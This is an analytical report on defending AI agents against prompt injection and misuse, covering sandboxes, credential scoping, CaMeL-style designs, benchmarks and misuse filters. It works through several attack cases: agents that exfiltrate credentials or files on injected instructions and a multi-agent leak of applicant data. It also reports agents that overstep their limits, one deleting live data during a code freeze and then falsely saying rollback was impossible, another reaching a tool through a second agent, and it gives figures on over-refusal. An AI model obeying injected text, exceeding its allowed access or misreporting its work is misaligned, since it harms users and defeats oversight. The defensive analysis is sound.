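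An allow-list can stop data theft that a model's own defences miss. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions. One step was to read the file holding the colleague's cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that the model's defences rely on what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instructions. A proxy that refused the outside address would have blocked the transfer in all 24 runs.

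However, the addresses on the list remain open. An outside party reported an attack on Cowork to Anthropic that used a file containing hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a password that identifies an account to an online service. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it was going to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. Anthropic now thinks of each entry on the list as permission to use every function at that address. It fixed the flaw by adding a check that allows only requests carrying the session's own token.

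In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, calls the allow-list the strongest control against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent can't send anything to a place the attacker controls. The Cowork attack shows that this is true only if no attacker can have an account at a permitted address, a condition few companies can meet. If the invoice agent can reach a popular file-sharing service, it can also reach an attacker's folder there. Data can also leave through the lookups that turn a website's name into a numerical address, so NVIDIA recommends restricting those to trusted servers. An allow-list also doesn't stop the agent from making a wrong payment through the company's own bank.

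### Credentials the agent never holds

An agent can use a service without holding the credential for it. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent sends changes to shared code through a proxy, using a separate credential that was made for the proxy. The proxy checks that the change is going to the permitted branch, attaches the real credential and forwards the request. Because the real credential never enters the sandbox, a hijacked agent can't leak it.

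The agent can still use the key through the proxy. If the invoice agent's proxy holds an administrator's password for the payment system and forwards every request, the agent can pay anyone. The credential therefore has to be narrow. OpenAI describes an arrangement in which each task starts with a token that records who requested the work and what that work includes. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each meant for a specific resource and action. One of these might let the invoice agent read a single supplier's purchase orders for 15 minutes.

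During an attack, the scope of a credential matters more than its expiry. An agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour could make 250 payments in 15 minutes if its credential allowed them. Expiry limits what a thief can do later. Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute report in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. A thief could use a permanent key for all of that time.

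OpenAI also warns that stopping an agent and withdrawing its access are separate jobs. A token the agent has passed to another service may remain valid after the task ends, and work already under way may continue after someone revokes the credential. Even a perfectly scoped credential does not prevent harm that falls within the task. For example, an agent allowed to pay one supplier's invoice can still pay a forged one.

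### Removing an action altogether

If a company most fears that an agent will delete its live database, Clinton advises removing "delete" from the agent's tools. Administrators of Anthropic's business products can do this separately for each connector, the link between an agent and an outside service. They might let an agent search and read records but never delete them, so that even if it follows an injected instruction, it has no "delete" tool to call.

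An agent blocked from doing something one way may be able to do it another way. Clinton notes that an agent with access to an engineer's browser or command line could use either to delete the database. OpenAI warns that an update can give a read-only connector write access, and advises companies to keep this access switched off until someone has reviewed it.

An agent that lacks a tool can also ask another agent to use it. Anthropic had an agent that helped with technical incidents by reading system logs, posting in the company chat and drafting documents. In November 2025 it moved the agent to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause of the fault before any engineer arrived and asked a second agent in the chat to write a fix. An engineer reviewed the code before it went live. Clinton reasonably counts this as a success for limits on access, since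 the agents could not change the live system on their own. But the first agent got code written without having a tool for it, so anyone assessing its blast radius has to include the tools of every agent it can message.

### Fewer prompts and more upkeep

Sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% when Anthropic's own staff used the company's product. Testers in Anthropic's approval experiment grew less alert as prompts accumulated, so developers who see fewer prompts might also answer them better. The 84% figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented or how many tasks failed for lack of a network connection.

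A task can fail because a coding agent needs a software package from an unlisted site, or because the invoice agent needs to check a new supplier's tax number on a government website. Suppose a company's agents attempt 200 tasks a month and one in twenty needs a new address. If an engineer takes half an hour to review and add each address, that takes five hours a month, and ten tasks have to wait. Attackers can rent space from cloud providers, so allowing a provider's whole domain to save those hours could also let agents connect to an attacker's site.

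Someone has to install the sandbox as well as configure each new capability. Claude Code's sandbox needs two supporting packages on Linux, according to Anthropic's documentation.

Exceptions tend to stay in place after they are needed. NVIDIA says a user's approval of an exception should never apply to later requests, because permission to change a start-up file once, for a good reason, could let an attacker change it later. Applied strictly, this rule could bring back the frequent prompts that the sandbox removed. NVIDIA tries to limit them by letting the agent work freely in most of its project folder and by allowing specific outside operations in advance. Some files stay off limits even if the user approves, and the agent has to ask about everything else. This works if the agent rarely has to ask, but if it asks often, people will probably go back to approving requests without reading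 them.

### What happened at Replit

Replit lets people build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was using it for what NDTV describes as a 12-day coding experiment. The agent deleted data from his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted live data, and wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible".

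It was possible because the app's development and live versions shared one database. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that sharing made changes simpler but put live data at risk. The freeze did not reduce the agent's access. According to SaaStr, Replit's architecture could not enforce a freeze, so it was only an instruction that the model could fail to follow.

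Masad said his team had worked over the weekend to start separating the databases automatically, and The Stack quotes him as saying this would prevent such deletions "categorically". According to Replit's *Development and production*, `DATABASE_URL` now points to the development database in the workspace where the agent runs and to the live database in the published app. An agent that repeated the July deletion would therefore destroy test records. It can still read live data through a read-only copy, so the separation protects the data from alteration much better than from disclosure.

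The agent's work reaches the live database when the user publishes a new version, which can change the database's structure by adding columns or tables, for example. Before applying these changes, Replit flags any that could remove data, offers a temporary copy of the live system for testing, and waits for the user's approval. A careless user can still lose data. For example, if the user fails to confirm that a column has been renamed, Replit drops the old column and its contents. But the user now makes one decision per release and can test the result first.

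The separation has several costs:

- Structural changes need a migration, a procedure that makes the same changes in the live database. Replit built an automated one, which does not copy triggers, functions or some other database objects.
- Publishing can take the app offline briefly.
- The live database incurs its own charges for storage and computing, although the computing charge pauses after five minutes without activity.
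- Test data and live data drift apart, and the user has to decide whether any of the test data is safe to copy across.

In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's forum, one user accepted the reasons for separating the development and production databases but found it "a little annoying" during active development. Another suggested pointing the live app at the development database, which would recreate the conditions of July 2025. In a second thread, *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a user complained that a large part of the process for structural changes was missing. These few comments came from people with a problem to report, so they don't show how common the difficulty was.

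### When recovery can replace approval

Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered his data manually, although the agent had told him that a rollback would not work. SaaStr blames the false answer partly on the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation. Replit (2025) gave the agent that access on 1 August. A company would still do better to keep recovery instructions where its staff can find them without asking the agent that caused the damage.

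If a mistake can be undone, the action may not need approval beforehand. The invented company's agents request 1,000 actions a day, of which 990 are reversible, and one of those 990 is harmful. A person who checked all 990 at ten seconds each would spend about 690 hours a year on them. At the 5% catch rate of tired testers, that person would stop 12 or 13 of the year's 250 harmful actions. If the company checked none of them and each mistake took an hour to reverse, it would spend 250 hours on repairs. Approval would save time only if an average mistake took more than 55 hours to repair.

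This calculation assumes that someone notices every mistake while a good copy still exists. Replit's database supplier at the time, Neon, typically kept up to seven days of history, so an error that went unnoticed for eight days might have been permanent. Restoring an old copy can also erase good work. Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* says a checkpoint holds the database as it was at the time it was made, so going back to Monday's version would remove Tuesday's orders unless someone had saved them separately. The backups also have to be out of the agent's reach, or one mistaken command could delete both the data and the copy.

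The time and storage that copies take vary between systems. DAPLab's *StateFork* (2026), a tool from Columbia University, measures both and gives agents the same commands for saving and restoring their environment on several kinds of container and virtual machine.

Drafts and staged changes delay any harmful step until someone has seen the result. Clinton suggests that an agent that reads the open web should only draft emails, not send them. At Anthropic, an internal agent writes more than half of the code that staff submit for review. It works in temporary virtual machines with no access to the keys for live systems, and a person reviews the code before Anthropic adopts it. The agent can then take hundreds of small steps without asking, and the reviewer judges the finished work. Reviewers can tire of drafts too, so this saves attention only if each draft replaces many approval requests.

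None of these methods can undo a disclosure, and having a person review drafts doesn't prevent every disclosure. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Even if a person approves every reply, the agent has already read the sensitive records and could disclose them through another permitted connection. The company can give the agent only the fields it needs for each reply and restrict where the agent can send data, but it has to do both before the agent opens the first case.

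## Agent designs that keep untrusted text away from sensitive actions

Sandboxes, allow-lists and narrow credentials limit what an agent can reach. Within those limits, the same model still reads a stranger's email and chooses the next tool call, so an attacker who controls the email may control the call. Researchers have proposed designs that separate reading outside text from choosing actions, so that the text can't determine what the agent does even if it completely misleads the model that reads it.

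### One stream for instructions and data

A language model receives everything as one sequence of text. The developer's instructions usually come first, then the user's request, then whatever the tools return, such as emails, web pages or invoices. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that software puts separators between these parts, but the model processes the separators and the text together, so text from a tool can imitate a request from the user. A hidden line about new bank details in a supplier's PDF can therefore affect the next tool call just as the accountant's own request can.

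Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model has no separate input for data. Developers can train it to give the user's words priority, which works most of the time, but an attacker can keep searching for wording that the training did not cover.

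The agent also cannot ignore every instruction it finds in outside text. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout page with the message "Please log in first", which an agent has to obey to finish the purchase. The same sort of instruction in a customer's review could be an attack.

### Six patterns and what each takes away

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the model. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs, each of which takes some ability away from the agent.

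An action-selector agent picks from a fixed list of actions and can't read the results. A customer service chatbot of this kind might send customers a link to their last order or direct them to the password settings. Instructions hidden in the order record never reach the model, but the chatbot also can't answer questions about the order's contents.

A plan-then-execute agent sets its list of actions before it reads any results, and can't change the list after reading them. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third step or change the address, though it can still change the body of the email.

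In the map-reduce pattern, the model that reads a document has no tools that could do harm and never processes the other documents. For example, to collect this month's invoices, the system gives each file to a separate copy of the model, which answers only whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the model to count it as an invoice, but the attacker could get the same result by sending an invoice.

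The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, gives tools to one model and has a second model, without tools, read untrusted text. The model with tools can't read that text or the second model's answers, which it refers to only by variable name. For example, it can request an email to the address stored in a variable, and ordinary software fills in the address when the email goes out.

Code-then-execute takes this further. The model writes a complete program for the task before the system reads anything untrusted, and the agent can do only what the program contains.

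The sixth pattern, context minimisation, deals with attacks in the user's own message. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, deletes the customer's message and writes its reply from the results. It no longer has the message when it replies, so it can't follow the instruction.

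All six patterns deliberately make agents less general, and some jobs leave little choice among them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications. An email and calendar assistant could use three of the patterns, but they list only the dual LLM pattern for a software engineering agent.

### How CaMeL handles one email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), implements the code-then-execute pattern and adds checks on the data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text when the plan calls for it. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan, makes the tool calls, and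 tags every value with its source and who may read it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in the team's "general" chat channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3 pm. The example adapts a three-line plan from Nikolaou and colleagues.

1. The privileged model writes the plan: read the channel, ask the quarantined model for Bob's address, and send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. It has read none of the messages and never will.
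2. The interpreter reads the channel and stores the messages. Their tags record that they came from the channel and that its members may read them.
3. The interpreter passes the messages to the quarantined model and asks for an email address. An attacker has posted a message telling any AI to forward the whole conversation and to give the attacker's address as Bob's. The quarantined model can't forward anything, but it may return the wrong address.
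4. The interpreter tags the address as a value that came from the channel through the quarantined model. Before it sends the email, it runs the policy for that tool. The policy is a short function that inspects the tool call, its arguments and their tags, and then allows or denies the call.

If the company has no policy, the attacker receives a note about a meeting at 3 pm. A policy that accepts only addresses from trusted sources would block the attacker's address, but also Bob's real one, because both would have come from the same untrusted channel. A better policy might accept any address in the staff directory. If the email contained salary data, a policy could use the record of permitted readers to refuse any recipient who had no right to see it.

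A fixed plan would make the invoice agent safer but would limit the flexibility that was the reason for using an agent. The plan might be to read the invoice, find the purchase order, compare the two and pay if they match. A policy could require the account number to come from the vendor record and never from the invoice, which would defeat the hidden line about new bank details. The agent also couldn't renew the lapsing document-signing subscription, since the plan contains no step for it. But if a purchase order were missing, the agent couldn't search the correspondence for an explanation unless the privileged model had included that step in the plan.

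CaMeL applies each policy only when the plan reaches the relevant call, so a forbidden last step can waste all the work before it. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before anything runs. It maps every path the plan could take and tests rules against the map. One rule might forbid any path that cuts a computer off from the network without the incident team's approval. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the privileged model, which can then revise the plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

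### Agents that pass text to other agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with three agents, each running its own copy of CaMeL without extra policies. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent queried the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A coordinating agent had the answer summarised without showing it to its privileged model, which CaMeL doesn't allow to read such text.

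The coordinating agent then put the summary into a sentence for a third agent, roughly "send this to Julie", followed by the text. The third agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a plan with an extra step. That step emailed the applicants' details to the attacker, even though every agent had followed CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, the same gap exists in any hierarchy of two or more CaMeL agents with a tool that returns untrusted data.

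Their repair gives agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for sealed data that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. On a benchmark with several cooperating agents, tested with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the repair. Agents complete fewer tasks with the repair, but the loss tends to shrink as models improve and was modest for the strongest. One of the researchers, Shumailov, also helped design CaMeL, so this is not an independent test.

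### Labels and Meta's Rule of Two

CaMeL's tags are based on an older security idea called information-flow control, which a company can use without writing a full plan in advance. Each piece of data carries a label, and anything computed from several pieces takes the label of the least trusted one. A rule stops untrusted data from reaching sensitive actions. ROPE, a system from 2026, accepts a sensitive value such as a payee only if it can trace the value back to the user.

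The simplest version keeps one label for the whole session, and the agent loses its sensitive tools once it reads anything untrusted. This is easy to build but works poorly for long tasks. If one document in 20 is untrusted, an agent that reads 30 documents in a session has a 79% chance of losing those tools. Labelling each value separately avoids much of this problem, provided the software can track which values influenced which. When a language model reads ten emails and writes one answer, the software usually has to assume that all ten influenced it.

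Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) turns a similar idea into a checklist. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The invoice agent needs all three, because it reads suppliers' PDFs, has access to bank details and makes payments. The company could split the job between two agents. The first would read the PDFs and fill in a form with a few fixed fields. It would have no access to bank details or payments. The second would receive only the form and pay using the bank details in the vendor record. The form still comes from untrusted text, so the split helps only if the form's fields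 are too narrow to carry instructions.

A manager can apply the rule in a few minutes without knowing how to program, but it is much coarser than CaMeL. An agent that reads the open web and can post publicly, but has no private data, satisfies the rule and could still publish an attacker's advertisement under the company's name. The rule also does not protect against error or overreach by an agent that reads only trusted documents. If a company's useful agents all need the three properties, the company has to rely on approval prompts again, with the fatigue they cause.

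### Task success on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark most often used for these defences, gives an agent tools in simulated settings such as a bank or a chat workspace, and plants attacks in the data the agent reads. Two of CaMeL's designers helped build AgentDojo. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the benchmark's 97 tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, a loss of about seven tasks.

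Results from 2026 are less favourable. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, against attacks that adapt to the defence. CaMeL protected best overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced task completion more than any other defence. Two filters that delete suspicious text cut task completion by a quarter to a half on every model, so CaMeL must have cut it by at least a quarter on those four.

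The choice of models probably explains part of the gap between seven points and a quarter or more. Most of the models that Ma and colleagues tested are small and cheap, and CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program without seeing the data first. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that stronger models lose less, which fits this explanation. A company that runs cheap models should therefore expect to lose more of the work its agents could otherwise do.

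Some structural defences lost fewer points. Progent, which restricts the agent's tools according to the user's request, and ROPE each lost at most seven. DRIFT, which makes an initial plan and uses a second check to approve departures from it, lost 18 points with GPT-4o-mini and 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5. ROPE's good result needs independent confirmation because Ma and several co-authors also designed ROPE.

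The adaptive attacks showed clearer differences between the defences than the older fixed attacks did. One filter, PIGuard, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28.0% of the adaptive attacks through. For DRIFT, which uses a language model in its checks, the share that got through rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. Rewording an attack should not help against CaMeL or ROPE if their policies are correct, because both systems track where a value came from and do not have to recognise an attack.

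### Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads

Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much the user leaves open. In some, the user specifies the action and every detail, such as a change of address. In others, the user specifies the action but leaves the details to a document, such as a request to pay the bill in a given file. In the most open kind, the action itself depends on the document, as when a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of the most open tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds.

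CaMeL can pay a bill, because the amount is only a value inserted into a plan that is already written, but it can't carry out the tasks on a to-do list, because the privileged model would have to read the list to plan the work. A fixed plan therefore rules out the most dangerous tasks, in which untrusted text determines what the agent does.

This limit is widespread. By Wang and colleagues' count, 34 of the 41 defences they surveyed can't do tasks in which the agent has permission to decide its next action from what it reads, though a few of the 34 can with a person's help. The count is based on designs described in papers up to October 2025, so it leaves out ROPE and other recent systems.

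Of the 41 defences in the survey, 33 add computation. Of these 33, 18 rely on another large language model and five on a smaller trained model. Seven of the 41 require large changes to the agent's structure, while about half can be added to an existing agent. In the survey's own tests with GPT-4o-mini, a defence called Task Shield took about three times as long as the undefended agent. Another, Progent, took 79% as long as the undefended agent, because it refused so much work early on that fewer than 30% of tasks succeeded.

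AgentDyn, Li and colleagues' benchmark, consists entirely of tasks that require replanning. They counted only six such tasks among AgentDojo's 97, close to the roughly seven that CaMeL lost there, though the match may be a coincidence. AgentDyn's 60 tasks cover shopping, software projects and daily life. They take seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The results below are for GPT-4o, except in the last row.

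| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text for the model | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the tools before the task starts | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan and checks departures from it | 30.0% | 0.8% |
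| CaMeL | Fixes the whole program in advance | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | A different model, trained to resist injection | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL's score of zero follows almost by definition, because every task in the test requires a step that the agent can't foresee, and CaMeL never takes such a step. The result shows that CaMeL is the wrong design for this kind of work, but it doesn't show how much of a real company's work is of this kind. If CaMeL completed 80% of the tasks that a model can plan in advance and none of the others, a company with 10% unplannable tasks would complete 72% of its work, and one with 50% would complete 40%.

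Li and colleagues also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation. That made the test easier to run, but a real agent could ask the user when its plan no longer fitted. Three of the researchers had worked on DRIFT, which did best among the structural defences.

### Guarantees or better-trained models

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on today's language models. They point to image recognition, where researchers have failed for more than a decade to stop small, deliberate changes to a picture from fooling a model. Three of the Beurer-Kellner group, Debenedetti, Fabian and Tramèr, also helped to design CaMeL. Li and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite from AgentDyn, suggesting that safety training may be the more practical defence.

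Results from recent models give their side some support. In Ma and colleagues' tests, only 0.3% of the fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. Adding DRIFT left that figure unchanged and cut completed tasks from 70.2% to 45.6%. Judged by those attacks alone, DRIFT would have reduced the work the company's agent completed by about a third without improving security.

But the fixed attacks are old and widely known, and Li and colleagues say newer models have probably trained on them. Against Claude Opus 4.7, attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts still succeeded 5–6% of the time. If an automatic reviewer cut that rate by two-thirds, as Codex's did in the Trajectory Labs test, a persistent attacker would still succeed about once in 55 campaigns. This is only a rough estimate because it combines results from different products.

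*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a weakness in trained models that the usual tests miss. Most benchmarks try to make the model do something unrelated to its task. Gong and colleagues instead tried to make small changes to an otherwise correct answer, such as giving a workshop's starting time as 11 a.m. instead of 10. On language tasks with up to three attempts each, attacks on Meta SecAlign 70B succeeded 3.2% of the time when the goal was unrelated to the task, 36.7% when it was to make the answer slightly wrong, and 18.4% when it was to add something harmful, such as a private phone number. The software that wrote these attacks had access to the user's request and a correct answer, which many real attackers would not have.

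A fixed plan would not prevent the wrong starting time either. In CaMeL, the quarantined model would write the announcement, and an injection could still change the time. Reader tags might stop the private phone number from going out, if a policy covered it. The guarantee covers actions and the flow of data, but not the truth of what the agent writes. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested defences that monitor tool calls. The defences stopped most attempts to switch the agent to a different tool, but many attacks that altered an amount, a calculation or the choice between two permitted steps still succeeded.

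The AgentDyn figures allow a rough estimate of how many completed tasks are lost for each attack prevented. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and 10 of them contain an attack, which is an invented rate. Adding DRIFT to GPT-4o would lose about 233 completed tasks and prevent 3.7 successful attacks, or about 63 lost tasks per attack prevented. If attacks were a hundred times rarer, that figure would rise to about 6,300. A company should readily accept losing 63 tasks to prevent an attack that sends its customers' bank details to a stranger, but it probably shouldn't accept losing 6,300 to prevent a misleading calendar entry.

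SecAlign appears to offer a better tradeoff, completing 55% of tasks with 9% of attacks succeeding. However, the Llama model it was built from completed only 10% of the tasks, so most of SecAlign's apparent usefulness may come from something other than its resistance to attacks, such as better handling of tools. The 9% was also measured against fixed attacks, and attackers who adapt would probably succeed more often.

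None of the 21 agent products in the survey by Wang and colleagues offered trust labels on data, although eight academic papers had proposed them. Sixteen products let users limit the agent's scope, and 14 let them write policies. The researchers think users don't naturally reason about the origin of data in the way labels require. They counted only features that users can see, so they might have missed a product that tracked origins in the background.

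Many companies can choose different designs for different tasks. Suppose the invoice agent receives 1,000 invoices a month, of which 800 are routine. A fixed-plan agent that completes 90% of the routine ones would pay 720 without anyone's help. The other 280 could go to a well-trained model that reads the correspondence and drafts a recommendation but can't make payments. If the accountant spends three minutes on each draft, that takes 14 hours a month, compared with 50 hours to check all 1,000 invoices by hand. Approval fatigue is also less likely with only about 13 drafts to review each working day.

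## Misuse filters and access tiers that also affect legitimate users

A company that builds agents on a commercial model can choose its own sandbox and agent design, but the model's provider decides how strict the misuse filter is. The filter protects outsiders from the model's users. Most users mean no harm, so the filter's mistakes mostly affect legitimate work.

### How a filter screens requests and answers

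Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company writes a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what the model may help with, generates example conversations from the rules, and trains the classifiers on those conversations. The rules are meant to allow college chemistry homework, for example, but not a request to make a chemical weapon.

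*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced an earlier version's separate request and answer classifiers with one that reads the answer alongside the request while the model is still writing. Attackers had exploited the separation by telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not read the request.

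Their newest version works in two stages, like Claude Code's automatic reviewer. First, a probe gives every exchange a danger score by applying a simple formula to numbers the model already computes as it writes. It averages the score over recent words so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. A larger classifier also reads any exchange that scores high enough, which was about 5.5% of traffic. The system then combines the two scores and blocks the answer if the result passes a threshold.

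When a filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the general public in June 2026, the request goes to a weaker Claude model, so the user can still get an answer.

### Moving the threshold

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the filter blocks even though Anthropic knows they are probably harmless. A wider margin catches more disguised attacks but also blocks more honest users. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model.

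Biology was the extreme case. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model in June with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement gives no miss rates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser threshold.

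Providers also have a commercial reason to be strict. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone for almost three weeks. The company then trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic says every other model it tested could write the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, users accepted more wrong blocks for very little added security. But Anthropic had a strong incentive to accept them, because a wrong block usually only frustrates a customer, while one publicised false negative had led to the suspension of what was then its best model.

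### Why most blocks hit harmless requests

The invoice agent's reviewer raised mostly false alarms because harmful payments were rare. Providers face a more severe version of this problem, because attacks are probably a much smaller share of their traffic. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks. The share of blocks that hit harmless requests is then:

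f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]

The table applies this to one million requests, using a filter assumed to catch 95% of harmful requests and block 0.1% of harmless ones. Those figures are close to rates Anthropic has reported in tests, but the attack rates are invented.

| Harmful requests in a million | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that hit harmless requests |
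|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 51% |
| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 99% |

The filter is equally accurate in every row. In the last row, the provider would have to cut wrong blocks by a factor of 100, without missing any more attacks, for even half of the filter's blocks to be correct.

A filter can still be worthwhile when 99% of its blocks are mistakes. In the last row, the provider interrupts about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. That is easy to justify if the filter stops real help with a biological weapon, but hard to justify if it withholds an explanation of a well-known software bug.

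### What the classifiers cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the original system added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The system also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals. It reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%.

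Anthropic estimates that the newest version of its misuse filter adds about 1% to computation. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the filter flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with three other designs. They paid testers to look for serious bypasses, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost of the filter (oldest design = 100) | Serious bypasses per million attempts | Real requests refused |
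|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The large saving in computation is plausible, because 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's figure of about 1%.

The other gains are less certain. Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the oldest design in the table refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop probably came from something other than the new design. The low bypass rate in the last row is based on one bypass in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate in the row above, testers would have found one or two bypasses, so the difference could easily be chance.

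These tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the results don't carry over to cybersecurity. Fable 5's filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's statement that requests to Fable 5 fall back to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. This rate isn't necessarily worse than 0.05% of requests, because a session can contain many requests. A filter that blocked 0.05% of requests at random would interrupt about 5% of 100-request sessions.

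Users can work around a block only if they know about it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that limited the model's help with developing frontier language models, without telling users when it applied. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and said it would make the safeguard visible. It also warned that users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

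### When defenders and attackers ask for the same thing

A chemistry student rarely needs instructions for making a nerve agent, but a security engineer often needs to know exactly how an attack works. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests for Fable 5 into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or hiding an intrusion, which the filter should always block.
- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and writing exploits. Anthropic blocks these until it has better ways to restrict them to people it trusts.
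- Low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. The filter blocks a large fraction of these as part of the safety margin.
- Benign uses, including log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to study it. The filter is not meant to block these.

Anthropic says that whether a use in the high-risk category is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A filter that reads only the conversation can't verify either.

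*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), published by Cisco's security research group Talos, argues that this uncertainty hurts defenders. When a model refuses to explain an exploit or unscramble malware, the analyst has to do the work by hand, possibly during an attack. Attackers can avoid this extra work by running a lightly restricted open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Bianco advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback that won't refuse.

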